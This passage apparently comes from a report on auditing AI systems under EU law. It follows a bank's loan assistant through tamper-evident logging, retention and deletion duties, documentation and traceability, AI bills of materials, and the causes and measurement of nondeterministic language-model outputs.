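The most informative entry in the loan assistant's log, "Section 4.2, revision 6", contains nothing about the applicant. The bank can therefore keep identifiers like this in the main log for years, and store her income, her debts and the full draft separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date.

### Making later changes detectable

If a log's owner can edit it without anyone noticing, the log is weak evidence for the owner's claims. In a tamper-evident log, others can detect later changes, even if they couldn't have prevented them.

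The main tool is a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte string. Changing a single character of the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use SHA-256 to build a hash chain. Each entry stores a hash of the previous entry's hash together with the new record. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting word instead. To check the log, an auditor's software recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

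Suppose that in October a manager changes "revision 6" to "revision 7" in the applicant's second entry. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the manager replaces that hash, the new one won't match the third entry, and so on down the chain, so the manager would have to recalculate every later hash in the log. Someone with full access can do this easily, because an ordinary laptop can compute eleven million hashes in under a minute.

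So the chain needs an anchor outside the bank. Every evening the bank could send its latest hash to a timestamping service or an external auditor. If someone rewrote the log, its final hash for the day would not match the outside copy. An outside copy of the final hash is also the only way to detect that entries have been deleted from the end of the log. Deleting the last hundred entries leaves a shorter chain with no broken links. Replaying that chain would not reveal the loss, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replay shows that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

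Hash chains are clumsy for checking a single entry. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a day and logs six events for each, it writes 10,980,000 entries in 183 days. To link the applicant's entry to the latest hash, the examiner has to work through every later entry, and the bank may have to show other customers' records.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The bank hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the root combines the hash of the pair AB with the hash of the pair CD. To prove that C is in the log, the bank hands over C, the hash of D and the hash of AB. The examiner hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash of AB, and checks that the final hash matches the root the bank published earlier.

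Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. For 10,980,000 entries, that is 23.4, rounded up to 24. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 768 bytes, about as much as 130 words of plain text, and it reveals nothing readable about any other applicant. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to check website certificates.

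Neither structure establishes that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If a bug made the assistant record "revision 7" while it fetched revision 6, the chain would preserve the mistake. An event that was never logged would leave no broken hash.

### Events that leave no entry

Companies use the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, to see which files it has opened for which employee. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that the log could omit a file access if a user asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving a trace in the log. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August but decided not to notify customers, so some companies may still be relying on incomplete records.

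A hash chain over that log would have verified without error. A second, independent count helps catch missing entries. The bank can have its document store list every page the assistant fetches, and compare that list with the assistant's log each night. It can also number the entries within each run. If an application has entries one, two, three, five and six, somebody should investigate the missing calculator call.

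Other omissions come from the log's design rather than a bug. A system log records only what happens in the system, so it usually misses how people used the output. Some researchers call this the interaction-trace gap. The last entry for the applicant shows that the officer had the draft open for 41 seconds and changed nothing. She may have read it carefully and agreed, or she may have been on the phone. The entry would be the same either way, so a bank that cites it as proof of human review is overstating its evidence.

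Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented hospital where an AI system drafts doctors' notes. After a cluster of reports of delayed follow-up on abnormal test results, the hospital needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. Ojewale and colleagues recommend linking each output to the decision it fed into, so that reviewers can judge how far people relied on the output. AESIA goes a little further in its example of a system that evaluates staff for promotion, where the record includes the final decision and its justification.

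The bank could likewise ask officers to type a reason for each refusal. This would help for a while, but busy people learn to paste the same sentence into every box. Recording mouse movements to catch them would bring back the staff surveillance that makes officers reluctant to overrule the assistant. It would be better to look for patterns in the data. If an officer accepts 400 drafts in a row, a colleague can review some of the files and see whether they agree with the decisions.

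### What developers record in practice

There is less evidence on logging practice than one would expect, given that the law requires it. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. They looked at how the projects used twenty software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability and security, and then at what the projects logged.

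Of 5,733 calls to these libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. Developers also rarely discussed these principles, which came up in 31 of a sample of 382 reported issues. The projects commonly logged performance but did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. An examiner who asked one of these teams whether its system had treated two groups differently last March would probably find no record that anyone had measured it.

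The percentages are a poor guide to how much developers care about privacy or fairness, because a program may call a privacy function hundreds of times and a fairness test once. Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about what they should log, but only 22 replied, fewer than one in a hundred of those invited. Public code on GitHub may also differ from the private systems of a regulated bank. But the study's result is more worrying because the researchers picked projects that already showed some attention to responsible AI, so the average project may well log less.

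If a bank kept a complete log of its system's recommendations and can lawfully link them to applicants' groups, an analyst can calculate in October what each group's refusal rate was in March, even if the bank didn't measure fairness at the time. An analyst can't reconstruct the individual entries from a monthly average.

Ojewale and colleagues offer evidence that better logging is feasible. Their opening example is a bank whose mortgage chatbot gave a customer unsuitable advice. In their design, every log entry has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and references to the model, dataset and deployment. The same log includes human decisions and technical events. When a manager approves a new version or waives a test, the entry records who did it, why, and on what conditions. In the mortgage example, the log would show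 who approved the policy update that failed to reach the chatbot.

They also published a small working Python library. It records training runs and model requests with a few added lines of code, and lets compliance staff enter approvals without changing the software. This shows that the parts fit together, but it demonstrates only selected features and is not a trial inside a bank with 10,000 applications a day. They also state that a trail gives the order of events but does not establish that one caused another. The bank would still have to interview people and test the system, and whether its log is good audit evidence is a separate question.

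### The duty to keep and the duty to delete

A complete log of the loan assistant would be a detailed file on the finances of more than a million people. EU data protection law requires the bank to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask the bank to erase their data, but it can refuse if a law requires it to keep the record or if it needs the record for a legal claim.

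During the six months for which the AI Act requires logs to be kept, the bank will therefore usually have good grounds to refuse an erasure request. After that, it needs its own justification for whatever it keeps. The possibility of a complaint is a reasonable ground for keeping the policy revision, the model version and the decision until the time for complaints has passed. It is a much weaker ground for keeping every applicant's full bank statements, particularly if they are already in the applicant's loan file.

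AESIA's guide requires someone to authorise and document each deletion, and nobody may destroy records that are part of a legal dispute without permission. The bank should also record who opens the logs, from where and with what level of access, since a curious employee can do as much damage with them as an outside attacker.

Courts can override even a careful deletion schedule. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within thirty days, and the order suspended that practice for a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

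OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not cover business customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores nothing after answering. A bank that sends applicants' files to a model company has good reason to ask for such an agreement, but would then have to rely entirely on its own log.

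The case gives the strongest practical argument for logging less, because a court cannot demand records the bank never made. But the refused applicant also has rights, and she is better off if the bank can find out what happened to her. Her interest in an explanation conflicts with her interest in privacy, since both concern the same six entries.

Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so tamper evidence could make the conflict worse. The bank can avoid this by keeping personal content in the separate store and putting only its hash in the log. When the content is due for deletion, the bank deletes it and leaves the hash, and the chain still verifies.

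A hash can reveal simple content, such as a monthly income, because an outsider can hash every plausible figure from €0 to €20,000 and see which one matches. The bank should therefore add a long random number to the content before hashing it, store that number with the content, and delete both together. Even then, a hash that the bank can still link to an applicant may count as personal data, so it needs its own deletion date.

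## Documentation and traceability: from a result back to its causes

The refused applicant's log entries show that on 12 March the assistant fetched revision 6 of the lending policy, ten days after revision 7 had replaced it. They don't show why the assistant still had the old revision, so an investigator needs more than the log to find out.

Technical documentation records how people built and tested a system and what they meant it to do. The bank might document that the assistant always works from the current lending policy, while the log shows that on 12 March it did not. Traceability supplies the links that explain the difference, from the log entry to the copy of the policy the assistant was using, from that copy to the program that should have updated it, and from the program to the people responsible. An investigator can follow such links backward from a result to its causes, or forward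 from a fault to everyone it affected.

### What the provider has to write down

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, a provider's documentation must show that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. Small companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended that option to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

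The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation under nine headings. They include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the changes the provider has made over the system's life. A provider that used another company's pre-trained model must describe how it integrated or modified that model. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, so an examiner knows whom to question.

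Annex IV suits a system that a provider trained on its own data better than it suits the loan assistant. It calls for a description of the training data but doesn't mention standing instructions or the documents a system looks up while it runs. The March fault lay in one of those documents. The bank could reasonably describe the instructions and the documents under the heading on system architecture.

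The ten-year retention period in *Article 18* also covers the provider's quality management records and its declaration of conformity. The period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, so a system that runs for twelve years could still be in use after it ends. The article doesn't expressly require the provider to keep superseded versions of the documentation. The bank should keep them anyway, because an examiner asking about a refusal in March 2028 will need the version that applied that month.

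### What the model company has to pass on

The bank can't document the model by itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, the model company must keep detailed documentation, including test results, for authorities that request it. It must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, although it may protect its trade secrets. Openly licensed models are exempt from both duties unless they are classified under the Act as models with systemic risk.

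The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information for companies like the bank, which covers the model's intended tasks, release date, size, input formats, licence and the origin of its training data. The list does not include test results or notice before the model's provider withdraws a version.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025, AGORA text) also commit to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after releasing a model and to answer requests from downstream companies, normally within 14 days. The code's *Model Documentation Form* marks which items they must give those companies even without a request.

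But signatories promise to hand over the most up-to-date documentation. If the bank asks in October about the model it used in March, it may receive a description of the replacement and have to argue that it needs the old one. It would be easier for the bank to save a copy of the documentation each time it adopts a new version.

For anything further, the bank depends on its written agreement with the model company. The 2026 amendments added AI models by name to the supplies that such an agreement must cover (European Commission, *Article 25* page). *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends that the supplier announce updates without being asked, since a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. It also recommends that the agreement let the customer request more information, including relevant logs, when it investigates an incident.

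The supplier's duty is harder to apply when there are several suppliers. If the bank rents the model through a cloud company, it may have no contract with the model's developer, and it may not know who supplied the data used to adapt the model. Schnurr proposes that each company collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. He would also confine the Article 25 duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the bank concerning the high-risk system. That is practical, but it would leave the bank relying on whatever its cloud company manages to obtain. (Microsoft and Apple were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.)

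In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of questions for the builders of a recruitment system. They concluded that a builder using another company's model may be unable to collect the evidence needed to answer these questions. Their system was a simplified example, so the paper identifies gaps in the evidence but doesn't measure how often a real bank would meet them.

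### How complete the documents are

Much of today's AI documentation follows two research proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe where a data set came from and how people collected it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, which report a model's intended uses, test conditions and limitations.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best overall measure of what model companies publish. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind the loan assistant.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. Two indicators matter particularly for traceability, one on whether the company discloses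 how it numbers and retires versions, and the other on whether it publishes a change log.

Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves. They used an AI agent to help with the search and checked each item it found.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

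The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues found that some companies no longer disclose information they used to, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The index covers only public information, so a bank may learn more under contract. It may also be able to choose a supplier with a better score, since companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than the rest. Choosing a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only partly solves the problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's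 definition requires.

### Following the links in both directions

Traceability is easiest to picture as a graph, a set of points called nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a decision, model version, instruction template, document collection, set of training data or approval. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first went into making the second. A backward search follows the arrows back from a result to find everything that went into it, directly or through other nodes. A forward search follows the arrows from a possible fault to find everything it could have affected.

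Suppose an investigator starts from the March refusal. The log links it to the assistant's draft, and links the draft to the applicant's records, the calculator's result, the model version, version 18 of the instructions and revision 6 of the policy. To trace the causes further back, the investigator needs other records.

Version 18 can be traced to the manager who approved it. Revision 6 can be traced to the assistant's document collection, the working copy of the policy that it searches, which dates from 28 February. A program should have rebuilt this copy every night, but the program's records show that it failed every night from 1 March because the policy team had moved its files to a new folder. The head of credit policy had approved revision 7 on 26 February, and nobody told the assistant's engineers. Only the model company can trace the model version to its training data.

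An arrow shows that something went into a result, but not that it changed the result. Revision 6 did change the result, because the applicant's 36% is above the old limit but below the new one. To find out whether the instructions mattered, the bank would have to run her file again with a different version of them.

The forward search starts from revision 6 and finds the roughly 90,000 refusals that followed its use in March. The bank can then narrow these to those where repayments were more than 35% but no more than 40% of income and the draft gave no other reason, which leaves about 1,500.

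The backward search also shows that the bank should search forward from the whole collection, not only from revision 6. The failed update left every page as it stood on 28 February, so other pages that the policy team changed in March were out of date too. If one of those changes was a new rule on counting overtime pay, a search from revision 6 alone would miss those affected.

Each search depends on particular links, and a missing one can spoil it without any obvious sign of trouble.

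| Missing link | Backward search | Forward search |
|---|---|---|
| Policy revision to draft | Cannot tell an old page from a current page that the model misread | Cannot tell which of the 90,000 refusals relied on the old page |
| Document collection to policy revision | Finds the old page but not the failed update | Misses people affected by other outdated pages |
| Draft to officer's decision | Cannot tell whether the officer followed the draft | Includes people who got a loan because an officer overruled the draft |
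| Approval to instructions | Cannot find who allowed version 18 into use | Cannot find what else went into use under the same approval |
| Training data to model version | Stops at the model's name | Cannot connect a fault in the data to any applicant |

Records are often not linked because different teams keep them. Ojewale and colleagues describe version information scattered across engineers' tracking tools, configuration files and email threads. They recommend that organisations assign version numbers to instructions, document collections and tool definitions, as they do for software, and record who made each change and when. They also recommend that organisations record which documentation they relied on when selecting a model. Otherwise an examiner can find out which model the organisation chose but not what it knew about the model at the time.

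### Hashes, pinned versions and bills of materials

A link is useful only if the name it points to always refers to the same thing. If an employee corrects a figure on the page labeled "Revision 6" without changing the label, the bank has two different texts with the same name.

The bank can avoid this with content hashes. Its software computes the SHA-256 hash of each page and uses it as the page's name, so a changed page gets a new name. The software can also name the whole collection by hashing the list of page hashes, and write that name in every log entry. Even an added space changes the name, so an investigator still has to compare the two texts to see whether the difference matters.

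The bank cannot recover a page from its hash, so it must keep the pages as well. To save space, it can store each distinct page only once. If five of 2,000 pages change each day, that comes to about 3,800 stored pages over a year, compared with 730,000 for full daily copies.

The equivalent for the model is version pinning, in which the bank requests one exact version instead of a general name that the model company can redirect to a newer model. The bank then decides when to change versions and can test the new one first.

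A bill of materials puts these names in one list. Software companies already use such lists to check whether their products contain a component with a known security flaw. A bill of materials for AI adds models, data and settings. The design in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of the training data and hashes of the model file, the packaged software around it and the outputs.

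They tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated version of the secure environments where researchers analyse sensitive data. They report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" and 63% less manual oversight. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had the model file and could hash it. The bank only sends requests to a model on another company's computers, so it can identify the model in its bill of materials only by the name and version that the company reports.

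Formats for AI bills of materials are still being developed. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) maps the required contents of an AI bill of materials to fields in SPDX 3.0, an existing format for software inventories, including fields for known bias and for how a data set is updated. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes several competing designs, including one for tracing individual decisions, and notes that none has yet become a formal standard.

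### Where the chain breaks

Even when the bank pins a version, the model company can silently change how it runs the model while keeping the version name. For example, it can save money by storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which is called quantization and can alter some answers. Wan and colleagues include disclosure of quantization among their indicators. Since the bank can't inspect the file, it needs a contract that requires the company to announce such changes too.

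Document collections break the chain more often because they change more often. Schnurr contrasts inputs that a company may set once, such as a model it has adapted to its own data, with collections that it updates continuously. The assistant stayed at version 3.2 throughout March, while its collection should have changed every night. If the bank's bill of materials lists only version 3.2, it will describe the assistant the same way on 1 March and 31 March. For this reason, *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that a fixed inventory is not enough for AI systems and that it must be possible to change their records without frequently regenerating the whole list.

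Model companies also retire old versions, and pinning only works until they do. An investigator can still find a retired model's name, its documentation and the decisions it contributed to, but nobody outside the company can run it on new inputs. Before the withdrawal date, the bank should therefore finish any tests it may later want to rely on.

### Documents that software writes

Engineers often object that documentation goes stale within weeks and that people write it to satisfy an auditor. Much of this is true. Ojewale and colleagues describe model cards and similar documents as snapshots of a system at one release, often compiled by hand. Bisconti and Galisai point out that frequent updates make a single evaluation at launch inadequate, but repeating the full evaluation after each update can be too expensive.

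Software can generate the documentation from the running system, listing the current model version, instructions, settings, test results and recent changes, and refresh it every night. On 2 March, a generated page for the assistant would have shown that its document collection was two days old, which even a carefully prepared handwritten document would not have shown.

Generated documents can also have all the required structure but contain little useful information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Every bill of materials had the required structure, but the fields that would help someone decide whether to use a model, such as its limitations and a meaningful description, were often weak or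 missing. The generator could only collect what the developers had published. Radanliev and colleagues also cite studies in which different tools produced different inventories of the same software.

Software also can't recover the reasons for a decision if nobody recorded them. Annex IV requires the assumptions behind the design and the trade-offs the provider accepted to be documented. The assistant's settings show a temperature of 0.2, but not why the engineers chose it, what else they tried, or which applicants they expected the assistant to handle badly.

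A more serious weakness is that a generated document can record a fault accurately without identifying it as a fault. On 12 March, it would have correctly listed revision 6 as the policy in use. A reader could recognise the error only if they knew that the assistant was supposed to use the current revision, and a person has to supply that information.

The bank therefore needs both kinds of document, produced separately. People should write down what the assistant is for, what it must always do and why, while software should record what is actually running. If engineers generate both documents from the same configuration, they will always agree, so comparing them will never reveal a mistake.

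## Reproducibility: getting the same result again

By October the bank knows that the assistant refused the applicant because a failed update had left it working from revision 6 of the lending policy. She could now reasonably ask the bank to run her file again. The result would depend on which versions and records the bank used, and a little on chance, because the assistant can give different recommendations for the same file on the same afternoon.

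### Four meanings of "the same result"

People use the word "reproducible" for four different things, and they often argue at cross purposes because of it.

| Meaning | What has to match | For the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Every character, when the same system gets the same input | The March set-up writes the same draft for her file every time |
| Stable distribution | How often each outcome occurs over many runs | "Refuse" comes up in about 98 runs out of 100, this week and next |
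| Repeated finding | The conclusion, when another team runs its own test | An outside laboratory picks its own files and also finds that nationality makes no difference |
| Replay | The reconstruction and the original run, step by step | An examiner rebuilds the six logged events of 12 March without calling the model |

A complaint calls mainly for replay, because the applicant wants to know what happened to her, and a new draft would show only what the assistant does now. If the log shows that the model had the right policy and figures and still got the answer wrong, the bank also needs the distribution of answers over repeated runs, to find out whether the model makes that mistake every time or once in fifty runs.

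Safety tests need the distribution of outputs across many runs. The assistant may cite an applicant's religion only once in a thousand runs, and reproducing a single output exactly can't measure how often that happens.

A regulator needs replay to check the bank's claims about one case, and a repeated finding to check its claims about the assistant in general. If the bank reports that the assistant treats men and women alike, the regulator learns little from seeing the bank's own test script produce the same number twice, because an outside team with its own files might get a different number.

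None of the three strictly requires identical output, but engineers usually use "reproducibility" to mean that, and most recent research is about it.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score zᵢ has probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

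Suppose the next word in the assistant's draft gives its decision. "Refuse" has a score of 2.00, "lend" has a score of 1.22, and every other token is unlikely enough to ignore.

| Temperature | Probability of "refuse" | Probability of "lend" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 1.0 | 68.6% | 31.4% |
| 2.0 | 59.6% | 40.4% |

The scores are the same in every row. At the assistant's actual setting of 0.2, this file gets the opposite recommendation about once in fifty runs, although the applicant and the policy haven't changed.

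This randomness is artificial, so engineers can repeat it. The software draws its numbers from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a demonstration with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, which should write exactly the same text when they sample with the same seed on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes most software take the highest-scoring token every time.

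Neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero guarantees the same output when a model runs on another company's computers. Some commercial services accept a seed but promise only their best effort to reproduce results, and outputs vary even at temperature zero.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

In floating-point arithmetic, computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so they round after every addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

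Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) shows that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. The test program took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. All of them were extremely close to zero, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for every token it writes.

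A graphics processor (GPU) divides a model's arithmetic among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. The programs that do this arithmetic, called kernels, almost never let the cores' finishing order decide the order of addition when a model is writing text. Thinking Machines Lab argues that finishing order is mostly not the reason two runs of the same file would add numbers in a different order, although it is the usual explanation. When the lab's test multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the result never changed.

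The results differ because the number of requests the server is handling changes. Model companies process many customers' requests together in batches, which makes much better use of a GPU. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core complete sums to work on. With a small one, it may split a single long sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then add up the parts. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The applicant's file might share a batch with three other requests at seven in the morning and with forty at 10:14. The server would give exactly the same answers to exactly the same set of requests, but no customer knows what the others are sending.

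Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch invariance, which means that the kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. The engineers had to change three operations. The hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier parts of the text, because kernels normally cut a long text into however many pieces will keep the cores busy. The engineers fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even when four pieces of 250 would suit the hardware better.

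They tested the problem by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

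The fix slows the server down. On a smaller model, a server that normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers needed 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds, or 62% longer than normal, with an improved version. The lab had made little effort to optimise the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the same kernels and reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

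### When a rounding error changes the answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. At temperature zero, they matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can be very different.

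In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured token probabilities directly instead of comparing finished texts. They ran four open models on four types of GPU, repeating each configuration 50 times with varying sets of other requests running alongside. They looked at the ten most likely tokens at each step. For about 90% of these, the probability varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and for about 1% it varied by as much as 5%. The large shifts were concentrated among tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

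Rounding affects the assistant's borderline cases more than its clear ones because of the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose rounding changes the gap between the scores of "refuse" and "lend" by 0.05, at temperature 1. If the two were level at 50%, the probability of "refuse" moves by about 1.2 percentage points. If "refuse" was at 98%, it moves by only about 0.1 points. Applicants in borderline cases are also the ones most likely to complain.

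Yuan and colleagues tested how the number of digits a computer keeps affects reproducibility. They ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Most models run in a 16-bit format, BF16, which has 7 bits for the digits of a number, while the older 32-bit FP32 has 23. With one small reasoning model and a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between combinations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

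The 90% figure measures differences in wording, but the model's accuracy on those problems varied across the combinations by a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. On a harder set of just 30 problems, the standard deviation was about nine points, so a bank can't assume that differences in wording are harmless. Using FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

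The two studies disagree about how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues, using a single GPU and batches of up to 16, found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues, using two or four GPUs and batches of up to 32, found more with smaller ones. Until somebody explains the disagreement, a bank shouldn't expect steadier answers from sending its requests at quiet times.

### Paying for identical output only where it matters

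On a shared server, one request that needs reproducible output can slow down all the others. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second across eleven requests. When one of the eleven needed identical output on every run, the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels this requires, and throughput fell to 415 tokens a second.

In their alternative, the model first produces a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way. A verifier then recomputes them in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user; otherwise, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. In their tests, more than half of the requests finished without the server going back. Requests that don't need identical output skip the check.

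The method works because two runs usually produce many identical tokens before they first differ. Gond and colleagues compared 350 answers generated on a busy server with answers to the same prompts generated one at a time. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

A bank would have to use such a mode for all 10,000 applications on the day they arrive, because it can't know which ones will lead to a complaint and need to be repeated. If the March draft came from the ordinary fast mode, the strictest rerun in October will produce a fixed answer, but not necessarily the one the applicant got. The model company's other customers could still use the fast mode if the strict one were applied only to requests that need it.

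### Rerunning March and replaying March

Even a perfectly repeatable model gives the same answer only when it gets the same input, and the loan assistant assembles its input afresh each time. If a loan officer resubmits the complainant's application in October, the assistant will fetch October's policy and her October income, so the rerun will test a slightly different applicant under different rules.

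According to Hydari and Iqbal, variation can enter an agent through sampling, the server, the documents and memory that the software gives the model, the rules for interpreting the model's output and retrying after errors, and the replies of outside tools and databases. A seed controls only the sampling, so results can still differ if a web page changes or a database times out.

Agents also amplify small differences. In an ordinary chat, a different token may slightly change a sentence, but in Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer support agent, it can determine whether the agent looks up an order or passes a refund dispute to a human. Another of their agents might query a database for "active" customers in one run and "active" or "pending" customers in the next, so all its later calculations will use a different set of customers.

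To repeat the March run properly, the bank has to supply the recorded policy pages, applicant's records, instructions and settings in place of the live ones. Tools are harder to reproduce because the model may send them different inputs in the rerun. In March the model called the calculator with €12,000 over 48 months. If it enters 36 months in the rerun, the recording contains no result for that input. The bank can run the calculator again if it has kept the same version. But an agent that queried a credit bureau in March can't now run a new query against the bureau's records as they stood then.

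The rerun also needs the March model, which the model company may have withdrawn. A bank that runs an open model can keep its own copy, but identical output may require the same type of GPU and the same software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its repeatable results can change if either one does.

Replay doesn't require the model. An examiner can reconstruct the March run from the assistant's log, so the bank can still answer the complaint after the model is no longer available. But replay can't show what would have happened under different conditions. To learn what the March model would have recommended with revision 7, someone has to run that model, because running its successor would only provide evidence about the successor.

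### How many reruns are enough

Suppose the bank still has the March model and reruns her file 50 times with the recorded inputs. The recommendation is "refuse" in all 50 drafts, and the bank tells the examiner that it is stable.

If the recommendation flips to "lend" in 2% of runs, the probability that 50 runs in a row all return "refuse" is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the bank would then give the examiner false reassurance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, the bank needs n runs such that 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so it needs 149 runs.

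| True flip rate | Chance that 50 runs show no flip | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Fifty matching runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a flip rate above 5.8%. Three divided by the number of runs approximates this limit.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the bank sends all 149 in one burst at three in the morning, they may share similar server conditions, and the result will look steadier than it would on a working day. The bank should spread the runs over busy and quiet hours.

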